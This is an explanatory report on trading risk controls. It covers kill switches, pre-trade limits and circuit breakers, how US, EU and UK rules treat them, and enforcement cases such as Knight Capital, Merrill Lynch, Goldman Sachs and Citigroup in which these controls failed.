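People who do stop can also be criticized in hindsight. In July 2015 the NYSE found a fault in its systems and deliberately halted trading for several hours. Allspaw (2019) recalled that the New York Times then published an opinion article treating the halt as unnecessary, although commentators had earlier condemned Knight for not halting. He and three colleagues had sent the newspaper a letter praising the NYSE for accepting a sure loss to avoid a worse one. Knight's staff faced a similar choice without knowing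 how large their loss would become.

The case shows that a firm can set a sensible limit, watch the account and still lose more than 200 times the limit if nothing connects the limit to the firm's orders. An automatic stop would probably have prevented most of Knight's loss, because the calculation holds even if the early pace was far below average. But a single failure cannot show how often such faults occur, or how many false halts a tight limit would cause at other firms. Nor does it show how reliably a connected limit works, because Knight never connected its own.

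## Kill switches: what they cancel, who can use them and what the law requires

Before Knight's failure, the US market access rule already required brokers to refuse orders above a pre-set threshold, but it does not specifically require them to cancel resting orders or to use a switch at an exchange. Masso (2013), in *Don't be killed by your brokers' market access kill switches*, told hedge funds that the SEC's order against Knight called on brokers to introduce fully automated "lock downs", but the order was a settlement that bound only Knight. People often say the law made kill switches compulsory after Knight's failure, which is only partly right for the United States. The European Union (EU) does require firms to be able to cancel their resting orders, under a regulation from 2017.

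### How the US switch became optional

The US exchanges first proposed a compulsory switch. On September 28, 2012, eight weeks after Knight's failure, executives from five exchange companies, the clearing company DTCC and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, sent the SEC the Industry Working Group's letter, *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012). Sixteen banks, brokers and trading firms also belonged to the group. The group argued that circuit breakers had not stopped the damage in time because prices had not moved far enough to trigger them, despite the huge number of orders. It wanted a control triggered by the size of a firm's positions instead.

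Each exchange would keep a running total for every member by working out the firm's net position in each share and adding up the sizes of those positions, long and short alike. This formula gives the $6.65 billion total for Knight, whereas subtracting its short positions from its long ones would give only $350 million.

The exchange would alert a firm that was approaching its limit, and the firm could raise the limit if its trading was genuine. If the firm went over the limit, the exchange would shut down its trading session. Trading would resume only after an authorised person at the firm gave verbal confirmation and the exchange accepted it. These limits would be "mandatory" for every broker that belonged to an exchange. The group reported that preliminary data showed the limits would have helped in recent incidents, but it did not include the data.

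An exchange would count only the trades on its own market, so a firm could build up positions on several exchanges without reaching the limit at any of them. The group therefore suggested that exchanges might confidentially tell one another when they halted a firm. It also wanted to study a combined control at the clearing house.

Nearly all the participants in a roundtable that the SEC (2012) scheduled for October 2 supported kill switches, though some urged caution, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). On August 22, 2013, a failure at an exchange stopped trading in Nasdaq-listed shares, and three weeks later Mary Jo White, who then chaired the SEC, met the heads of the exchanges. Among the next steps, the SEC (2013) listed rule amendments "to implement 'kill switches'" that would let the exchanges shut down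 trading when technology failed. White was asking the exchanges to change their own rules, and the SEC's statement did not propose a new duty for brokers.

The exchanges replied on November 12 in a joint statement that the exchange group ICE published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure* (2013). After a year of work, they had not agreed on a common kill switch for shares. The options exchanges already had kill switches and agreed to improve them.

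By February 2014 the switch had become voluntary, at least at Phlx, an exchange in the Nasdaq group. Its Federal Register filing, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NASDAQ OMX PHLX LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2014), describes the switch as "an optional tool offered at no charge". Phlx said it had coordinated with other exchanges and FINRA to deliver a standard level of protection. The standard covered what exchanges would offer, and firms could still choose not to use the switch. Phlx did not explain why the mandatory limits of 2012 had become optional.

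### From the first warning to the restart

A firm can use the Phlx switch by setting a daily limit for any or all of the identifiers under which it sends orders, and it can change a limit during the day. Phlx adds up the value of the trades made under each identifier that has a limit and emails the firm when the total reaches 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of that limit. If the total exceeds the limit, the exchange's system immediately closes the connection for new orders and cancels every open order under that identifier, without needing anyone's approval. The firm and the exchange's operations staff then receive a notice with the number of cancelled orders.

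Suppose a firm with a $10 million limit has bought $9.8 million of shares and has another $3 million in resting orders. The firm has received all five warnings, but the switch has not triggered because resting orders do not count towards the total. If a seller accepts one order for $300,000, the total rises to $10.1 million and Phlx cancels the remaining $2.7 million of orders. If sellers accept all the orders at once, the firm will own $12.8 million of shares and Phlx will have no orders left to cancel.

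This resembles the method that Goldman Sachs suggested and the SEC rejected in 2010, but Phlx offered its switch in addition to pre-trade controls, not in place of them.

The switch stops everything under one identifier. If several trading desks share an identifier, a mistake at one desk will stop them all, and Phlx pointed out that such desks could not have separate limits. A firm with several identifiers can keep trading under the others. It can also keep trading on other exchanges, which is useful if only one desk has a problem but dangerous if the fault is in a router that serves every market.

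To resume trading, the firm must contact Phlx's operations staff and explain what triggered the switch and why it is safe to start again, after which the staff reopen the connection. Phlx set no test for the explanation, and its staff would have trouble checking it because they cannot inspect the firm's software. A firm could also give an honest explanation that is wrong, as Knight's own engineers misjudged the cause of their problem on the day.

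Phlx later proposed a switch for options that a person at the firm can operate. Under the proposal, which the SEC published in 2016, the firm sends the exchange a message to remove its quotes, cancel its open orders and block new ones. This switch was also optional. A person can respond to signs of trouble that don't show up in a total, but has to notice them first, and the firm's systems may be too badly damaged to send the message. Nasdaq ISE, another options exchange, planned to address the second problem by adding a screen that does not depend on the firm's systems, according to FinanceFeeds' *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection*.

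Exchanges continue to change these tools. In 2021, Phlx filed to retire its switch for removing quotes (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq PHLX, LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, Federal Register, 2021). The Nasdaq Options Market proposed amending its kill switch rule in connection with its move to a new trading platform from July 27, 2026, according to a copy of the notice on Bureauify.

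### Futures and the withdrawal of Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), rather than the SEC, regulates most US futures trading. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, and revised them in November 2016. According to *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework*, by the law firm Davis Polk, the rules would have required firms at several stages of a trade to run pre-trade controls.

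On June 25, 2020, CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose general principles instead, the futures industry body FIA reported in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). In its notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC listed commenters' objections that the rules were too prescriptive, that the controls could duplicate one another and that the benefits did not justify the costs. The commissioners adopted the principles on December 8 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*).

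The complaint about duplication conflicts with the advice the exchanges and brokers gave the SEC in 2012, when they recommended several overlapping checks because no single safeguard would catch everything. Duplicate checks cost money, and they add little if they rely on the same software or data. But an exchange's check can still work when a broker's has failed, provided the two are independent.

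The new principles require each futures exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, such as a malfunctioning system that sends too many messages. *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this requirement as proposed. *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*, by Morgan Lewis, notes that the CFTC named the kill switch at CME, a large futures exchange, as an example of existing practice that fitted the principles. An exchange can therefore use a kill switch to help it comply, but the principles do not directly require trading firms to have one.

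### The European duty

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel their open orders immediately in an emergency. A firm must be able to cancel some or all of these orders, on any or all of the venues it uses, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

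The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was asked whether a firm's kill functionality had to work from a single button, and answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that it did not. Firms with several trading systems can combine switches and written procedures, as long as a single decision by the firm leads to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. A procedure that required separate approval from each trading desk would presumably not comply.

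Article 12 requires only that a firm be able to cancel orders. It does not specify when the firm must do so or require a threshold that triggers cancellation automatically. It also does not cover new orders, so if a firm only cancelled existing ones, a faulty algorithm could replace them within milliseconds. Article 15 covers new orders separately by requiring controls that block orders outside set limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages.

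Trading venues in the EU have their own duty under Article 18 of a companion regulation, which appears in the FCA Handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). A venue must operate a kill switch when a member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, and after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member from trading.

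| Switch | What sets it off | Resting orders | New orders | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industry proposal, 2012 | Positions exceed a limit | Not specified | Blocked | Yes, for all member brokers |
| Phlx, 2014 | Completed trades exceed the firm's limit | Cancelled | Blocked | No |
| Phlx options, 2016 | A message from the firm | Cancelled, with quotes | Blocked | No |
| EU firm, Article 12 | The firm's decision | Any or all cancelled | Covered by Article 15 | Yes, for algorithmic traders |
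| EU venue, Article 18 | A member's request, duplicate orders or a suspension | Cancelled | Not specified | Yes, for venues |

The duty on firms has not changed much since. In February 2026 ESMA published a supervisory briefing, which is guidance for national regulators and does not bind firms. ESMA (2026) recommended that firms consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its kill switch logic, and that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA also addressed the kind of fault that ruined Knight. When an algorithm sends child orders automatically, it expects the firm to check that their combined value or volume does not exceed that of the parent order.

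The briefing followed a 2024 review by European regulators, which found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA also advised firms to consider trading signals from AI models when setting their limits.

The UK kept Article 12 after leaving the EU. FX Algo News's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reported that the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had recently reviewed controls at a sample of firms that trade with their own money. The review described good and weak practice. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys continued to list the kill switch among firms' obligations. In the EU, a December 2025 proposal would move many of the rules for trading venues into a different regulation. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) set out six topics for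 member states to discuss in March, and kill switches were not among them.

### When a stop leaves a trade half finished

A firm that stops trading still owns whatever it has bought. This is a particular problem for firms that hedge, which means holding one position to offset the risk of another. A kill switch that acts between the two trades can leave the firm with a risk it never intended to take.

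The formula the industry proposed in 2012 could make this more likely. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares in one fund at $50 and plans to sell short 10,000 shares in an almost identical fund, also at $50. If the market fell, the gain on the second fund would offset the loss on the first. But the formula adds the two positions together, so the hedge counts as additional exposure. The purchase uses $500,000 of a $750,000 limit. The firm then sells the second fund short in batches of 1,000 shares, and the sixth batch takes the total to $800,000. The exchange shuts down the session with 4,000 shares still unhedged. If both funds then fall by 5%, the firm loses $25,000 on its purchase and gains only $15,000 on its short sales.

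A higher limit would have prevented that halt, but it would also have let a real fault run longer. The formula cannot subtract one position from the other either, because that would have hidden almost all of Knight's exposure.

Kill switches can also harm a broker's customers. Masso noted that many hedge funds use dozens of brokers, each with its own limits and shutdown procedures, and that a fund might not know which of its orders had been filled when one broker stopped trading. A fund could also lose access through someone else's mistake if it shares a connection with another client or if the broker reaches a firm-wide limit. Masso was chief executive of a vendor, Succession Systems, but the problem is real for any customer who needs to trade during a false halt.

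Executives at the SEC's roundtable raised similar concerns, and some warned against a switch that might trip too easily, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”*. The phrase “big red easy button” came from Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, whom MacSweeney quoted in *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable*. Panellists wanted several layers of thresholds and time for a firm to explain itself before the switch acted, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the industry association SIFMA.

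Warnings give a firm time to correct a limit that is too low or to finish a hedge. ESMA strongly recommends "soft blocks", which alert a trader before an order reaches a limit and which the trader can override. Firms must also have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override on their own. But warnings help only when exposure builds up slowly. At Knight's average pace, a firm with a $10 million limit would reach it about two seconds after the first Phlx email, which is sent at $5 million. If the exchange then allowed one minute for an explanation, the firm could add almost $150 million of positions.

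A switch can also stop only part of a firm's trading. ESMA describes responses that stop one algorithm from trading a single security, or for a single client, before the firm resorts to cancelling everything. Firms can do this because the EU requires them to identify the algorithm behind each order. If a firm cannot tell which system is at fault, as Knight could not tell from its holding account, it would be safer to stop everything and then restart the systems that prove sound.

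Masso suggested that customers ask their brokers about a "close only" mode, in which a firm can send orders that reduce its positions but not orders that increase them. In the example, the firm could sell 4,000 shares of the first fund, which would leave it long 6,000 shares of that fund and short 6,000 of the second, with no exposure to a general fall. It could not finish the hedge by selling more of the second fund, because that would increase its short position. The Phlx switch of 2014 has no such mode and blocks orders "of any type".

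Close only also depends on accurate records. If a faulty system shows that the firm owns 10,000 shares when it has already sold them, an order to sell another 10,000 would look like a reduction but would create a new short position. The 2012 industry letter recommended that firms check their own figures against drop copies, which are separate reports of their orders and trades that come directly from the exchange. A halted firm could also use these to see which of its orders had been filled. Each drop copy covers only one exchange, so the firm would have to combine them to see its total position.

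The rules do not show how well these compromises work in practice. The Phlx rule does not require the exchange to publish how many firms set a limit, how often the switch activates or how long firms wait to resume trading. The exchange could count the activations, since its staff receive a notice of each one. ESMA expects firms to record how often their pre-trade controls trigger, but for their own reviews, not for publication. Even a public count would not be enough to judge a limit unless it separated halts caused by real faults from false halts.

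## Enforcement cases in which the controls existed and failed

Knight had a limit that no software enforced. Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and other firms had controls that could refuse orders automatically, but regulators' penalty notices describe how expensive mistakes still got through. In most of these cases the software worked as configured, and the failures came from where people set the limits, which orders they applied them to and what they did when a control was triggered.

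### Limits too high to refuse anything

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, had four hard blocks, which traders cannot override. They checked an order's size in shares, its value, its price and whether it duplicated another order. When brokers had to start complying with the market access rule in July 2011, the value limit for most orders from Merrill's institutional desk was $250 million, according to SEC Actions' legal summary, *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. The size limit ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares.

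The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) says Merrill Lynch's trading limits were "so high that it rendered them ineffective". Merrill applied a limit of 5 million shares to one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal 63 days of normal trading and still pass.

Merrill's orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In September 2012, a customer asked Merrill to buy 200,000 shares of Tyco International over a day. A trader sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%, also in less than two seconds. Both orders were less than a tenth of 5 million shares.

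After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some of its limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. The lower limit would have blocked both the Tyco and Qualys orders. It need not block large customers' orders, provided the broker applies it after the algorithm has split up the parent order. If Merrill had handled the Tyco order correctly, the order would have reached the market as many small child orders.

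Merrill reviewed its controls during this period and confirmed that the blocks worked as expected, but its reviewers did not consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful. A reviewer might send an order for 26 million shares, see the system refuse it and record a pass. Knight's reviewers made much the same mistake.

Nothing stopped the bad orders, which traded within seconds. A Merrill representative told Fox Business that exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that the firm knew of no client who was harmed (*Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*). Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the market access rule. Several exchanges fined it another $3 million (Markets Media, *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*).

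### Blocks that staff lifted or worked around

At Goldman Sachs, an automatic block did trigger, but an employee switched it off. On August 20, 2013, the firm was running new software that matched its own options orders with those of its clients. (An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price.) Goldman's orders were supposed to stay inside the firm until a client's order matched them. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, and that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

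Goldman had a price check, but it allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during the day. The SEC concluded that the daytime range would have caught thousands of the orders. Goldman also had blocks that cut off outgoing options orders when the message rate passed a set level. The SEC called these "circuit breakers", although they applied only to Goldman's own orders.

Staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the opening and for two minutes after it, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems, lifted them because he believed he had the authority and because no one objected. Goldman had a policy on lifting the blocks, but the SEC found that the responsible employees did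 not fully understand it.

A high message rate can have an innocent cause, such as a busy market, so a firm needs a way to lift such a block. But whoever lifts it should first find out what triggered it. Under the Phlx rule, a firm had to explain itself to the exchange's staff before it could trade again. At Goldman, one employee could restart the orders on his own, and he took his colleagues' silence as consent. If Goldman had required a second person to approve the restart, the block would have stayed in place when nobody replied.

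Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had already sent, but some were still at the exchanges when trading began. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which reduced the loss to about $38 million. These trades were easier to undo than Knight's because the $1 price was obviously wrong.

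The SEC fined Goldman $7 million and also found a weakness that had played no part in the incident. Goldman checked only every 30 minutes how much of its capital limit it was using, and had no automatic way to shut off orders if it exceeded it. At the average pace of Knight's faulty orders, a firm would add $4.4 billion of positions between checks.

Staff can also defeat a block without switching it off. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes a case from May 2018 at Citigroup's London broker. Citigroup sent an exchange two matching orders, one to buy and one to sell 3.5 million shares, so that a client could move its holding from another bank. The exchange refused both because each was worth more than its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed only that the purchase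 had been refused, so they split that order into two smaller ones and sent the first. The broker bought 2 million shares without selling any, pushed up the price and lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked, but the staff got around it without knowing that the order was half of a pair.

### Warnings that a trader could dismiss

Citigroup's London broker made a much larger error on May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order was for a basket, a group of shares traded together, based on a European share index. The trader could enter its size in dollars or in units of the index, and typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created instructions to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

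One field on the screen should have shown the basket's value. The outside data feed that supplied the index price was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed –58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among the 711. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader could either override them all with one click or cancel the whole basket. The trader overrode them without reading the list.

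A soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million should have produced the most useful warning. It triggered, but it could not display the basket's value because market data was missing. The warning read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the total value of a basket), and it was at the bottom of the list. A final confirmation window did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

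Citigroup shares the blame with the trader, because it had accustomed its traders to warnings that did not matter. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up and missed a real problem. That trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

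Hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares worked better, stopping 58 orders worth $248 billion. The FCA's total of $255 billion blocked also includes seven orders, worth $7 billion, that no size limit had caught. Those orders did not go through because data was missing or the market was closed for the holiday.

The remaining 284 orders, worth $189 billion, went to an algorithm that would spread the sales over the day. It sent only small slices to the exchanges, which gave Citigroup some time. As the algorithm sold, automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion. One control, which suspended an order if the share price moved by 15% after the order arrived, stopped only eight orders. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

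People monitoring the system had several chances to notice. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, so another desk was covering. Within seconds of the start, that desk had 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. It called other desks and checked news services to find out why the market was falling, but did not pass the alerts on. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

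By then the trader had found the mistake on a risk screen opened at 09:07. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, and it was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket and succeeded at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the algorithm received it. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid penalties of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

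Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but its London desk had no such limit until 11 days after the error. The New York limit stood at $4 billion in 2022, so it would have cancelled the entire $444 billion basket, as the FCA concluded. But $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had added a zero and entered $580 million, the limit would not have stopped the basket. Citigroup also reduced the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, which gives better protection against smaller mistakes.

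### Orders that miss the check

Citigroup had a second hard limit that would have stopped the whole basket, but the firm applied it only to orders that skipped its algorithms. The limit blocked any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. The trader's basket went through an algorithm, where orders above 30% of that volume triggered only a soft warning. Outside reviewers later found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed the gap.

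In January 2021, Citigroup's business side asked its technology staff to turn off some checks in the router because another system already performed them. Futures firms had complained about this kind of duplication when they opposed Regulation AT. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled the router's tests for duplicate child orders, excessive volume and wrong prices.

Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one client. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert, because the alerts came from the disabled check. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27. A support team asked the trading desk for approval and then cancelled the parent order by hand, which ended the flow by 14:45, after the router had produced 1,066,493 child orders. At a steady rate, that many orders would have taken about half an hour to send, and about 60% of them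 would have gone out after the exchange spotted the problem.

In June 2014 the SEC accused the broker Wedbush of letting customers set and change their own compliance settings on trading platforms they leased from outside suppliers. Newman, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Recent regulatory developments provide some clarifications regarding the market access rule* that Wedbush had no contract with those suppliers. The SEC had rejected this kind of "policing itself" when it wrote the market access rule. Wedbush later paid a penalty of $2.44 million.

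A 2026 settlement with the exchange Nasdaq Texas involved several of these problems at one broker. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the broker's predecessor did not apply its price check to orders that clients had amended electronically, so a client could have passed the check with a normal price and then changed it to a wrong one. The broker had also set the check at 5% for shares priced above $50, looser than the exchange's 3% guideline for clearly erroneous trades, and it had no system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. These are basic faults, and the market access rule had been in force for some 15 years.

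A control can also act too late. In Hong Kong, the regulator fined the broker Bright Smart HK$2.8 million over wash trades, which create a false impression of activity because the shares' real owner does not change. According to The Standard's *SFC fines Bright Smart Securities $2.8m for internal control failures*, the broker introduced a way to block these trades in March 2024, but staff had to apply the block by hand and did so only after detecting a second instance. The broker also counted several wash trades by one account on the same day as a single instance.

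| Case | Control | Why it failed | What stopped the orders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 2012–2014 | Hard limits on order size and value | Limits far above normal orders | Nothing, though exchanges later cancelled many trades | Orders traded within seconds |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Price check and message-rate blocks | Check too wide before the opening, and staff lifted the blocks | Goldman stopped creating orders and began cancelling them | Under an hour, with some trades after the opening |
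| Citigroup, May 2021 | Duplicate, volume and price checks | A software bug had disabled them | Support staff cancelled the parent order | About 30 minutes |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Soft warnings and limits on single orders | Trader dismissed the warnings, and London had no hard limit on baskets | The trader cancelled the basket | 14 minutes |
| Bright Smart, 2023–2025 | Manual blocking of wash trades | Blocking began after a second detected instance | Staff, if they detected a second instance | Wash trades continued over 22 months |

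Several of these failures probably came from trying to avoid false halts. Citigroup widened its price control to stop it from repeatedly suspending orders in a volatile market, and its traders dismissed warnings because most had been harmless. Both steps were reasonable at first, but the firm kept the looser setting after the reason for it had gone. An expiry date on the 15% limit would have forced the firm to review it.

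Firms also need to know who is changing their limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders changed a limit on the size of electronic price quotes about 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required, not knowing they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit and so loosened the control, but the firm had no reliable way to catch them. Regulators are still finding similar weaknesses. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures led to monitoring gaps and unintended positions.

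### Why these cases give no failure rate

Enforcement cases don't show how often controls fail, because regulators publish a case only when a control has failed and someone has noticed. When a control blocks a bad order, the firm corrects the order and the public never hears about it. The SEC's announcement about Merrill, for example, gives 15 disruptions but not the number of bad orders that Merrill's controls blocked. The failure rate would be 50% if they blocked another 15 in the same period, and 1% if they blocked 1,485.

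The cases are also not a random sample of failures, because regulators are more likely to investigate an order that visibly moves prices or causes a large loss. Merrill had its high limits in place by July 2011, more than a year before the first disruption the SEC counted. A firm with equally poor limits that never sent a large mistaken order would probably not appear in the record. Citigroup's runaway router of 2021 appears in the PRA's notice as background to a penalty that followed the much larger error of 2022.

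Penalties are a poor guide to how serious a failure was. The SEC fined Merrill slightly more than Knight, even though Knight's error nearly ruined the firm. The SEC's other penalties under the rule up to 2016 included $5 million for Latour Trading and $4 million for Morgan Stanley. The number and size of fines depend on what regulators choose to pursue and what firms agree to pay.

All the penalties in the main cases came from settlements. Goldman and Merrill neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and Citigroup received a 30% discount from each UK regulator for settling early. As with Knight, the findings are more reliable on what the systems did than on other points. Claims about what better controls would have changed vary in strength. The FCA was certain that a hard limit would have stopped Citigroup's basket, but said only that better monitoring "may" have led to an earlier cancellation.

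Citigroup's internal audits, which the PRA quoted, provide the closest figure to a success rate. In November 2020 auditors tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, in the business that later made the $444 billion error, and judged 61% of the controls effective. That figure reflects the auditors' opinion of the controls, not how many bad orders they stopped, and it comes from one firm that regulators had already found reason to investigate.

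## Circuit breakers: how market halts work and what studies of them found

Exchanges record the time of each circuit breaker halt to the second and the prices before and after it, so researchers know far more about market halts than about kill switches or pre-trade controls. But they still disagree about whether a halt calms a falling market. Some argue that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it happens, which helps to cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

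### The market-wide halt

US exchanges stop all trading in shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three triggers. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, they work like this:

| Level | Fall | Index value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
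| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index fell to 5,580, recovered to 5,700 after the halt and then fell again, trading would continue until the index reached 5,220. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only Level 3 applies.

Market-wide halts in the share market are automatic. A central data system receives the index value every second and compares it with the three triggers. When the index crosses one, the system alerts the exchanges, and each exchange sends a halt message for every share it lists. This description comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, FINRA and six advisers from investment and trading firms.

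A kill switch usually cancels a firm's resting orders, but a market-wide halt leaves most resting orders in place. Traders can cancel their own orders during the halt. For the shares it lists, the NYSE also accepts new orders for the auction that restarts trading, which matches buy and sell orders at a single price. The halt therefore gives traders 15 minutes to withdraw orders they placed before prices fell and to decide what they would now pay.

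### Price bands on single shares

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets the bands on individual shares. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. A band's width depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large US companies, along with some widely traded funds. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

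| Previous close | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 shares above $3.

For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $40, the 5% band runs from $38 to $42. If heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $38, the share enters a "limit state", in which it can trade at $38 but not below. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at $38, or sellers cancel those offers, within 15 seconds. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on every market for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

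The reference price is a five-minute average, so it falls as the share price falls. The bands therefore stop sudden falls but allow large, gradual ones. A share that fell steadily by 4% every ten minutes would lose about 22% in an hour without reaching its lower band.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. About nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. Pauses rose 22% from 2024, and Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65% of them.

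The committee, whose members represent the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. But its tables don't distinguish a pause after a typing error from a pause after a genuine takeover bid, so the figures can't show how many were false halts.

Exchanges plan to start trading overnight in December 2026, with looser protection. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands of 20% between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., measured from both the closing price and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. A share that closed at $40 and last traded at $41 could trade between $32 and $49.20. Reaching either limit would not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange could still halt the share, but only for the rest of the overnight session, so that trading would resume when more buyers and sellers were present.

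### Triggers too low, then too high

The exchanges have changed the market-wide triggers three times since 1988, and the Working Group compared the changes to a pendulum. The first version came after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by 22.6% on October 19, 1987. It halted trading after falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then 12% and 19% of the index.

A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage of an index as the index rises. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by October 27 of that year a 350-point fall in the Dow was only 4.5%. The Dow had fallen that far by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered the second halt and closed the market for the day.

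SEC staff later noted that the Dow had been down by as much as 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The exchanges switched the triggers to percentages in 1998 and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%.

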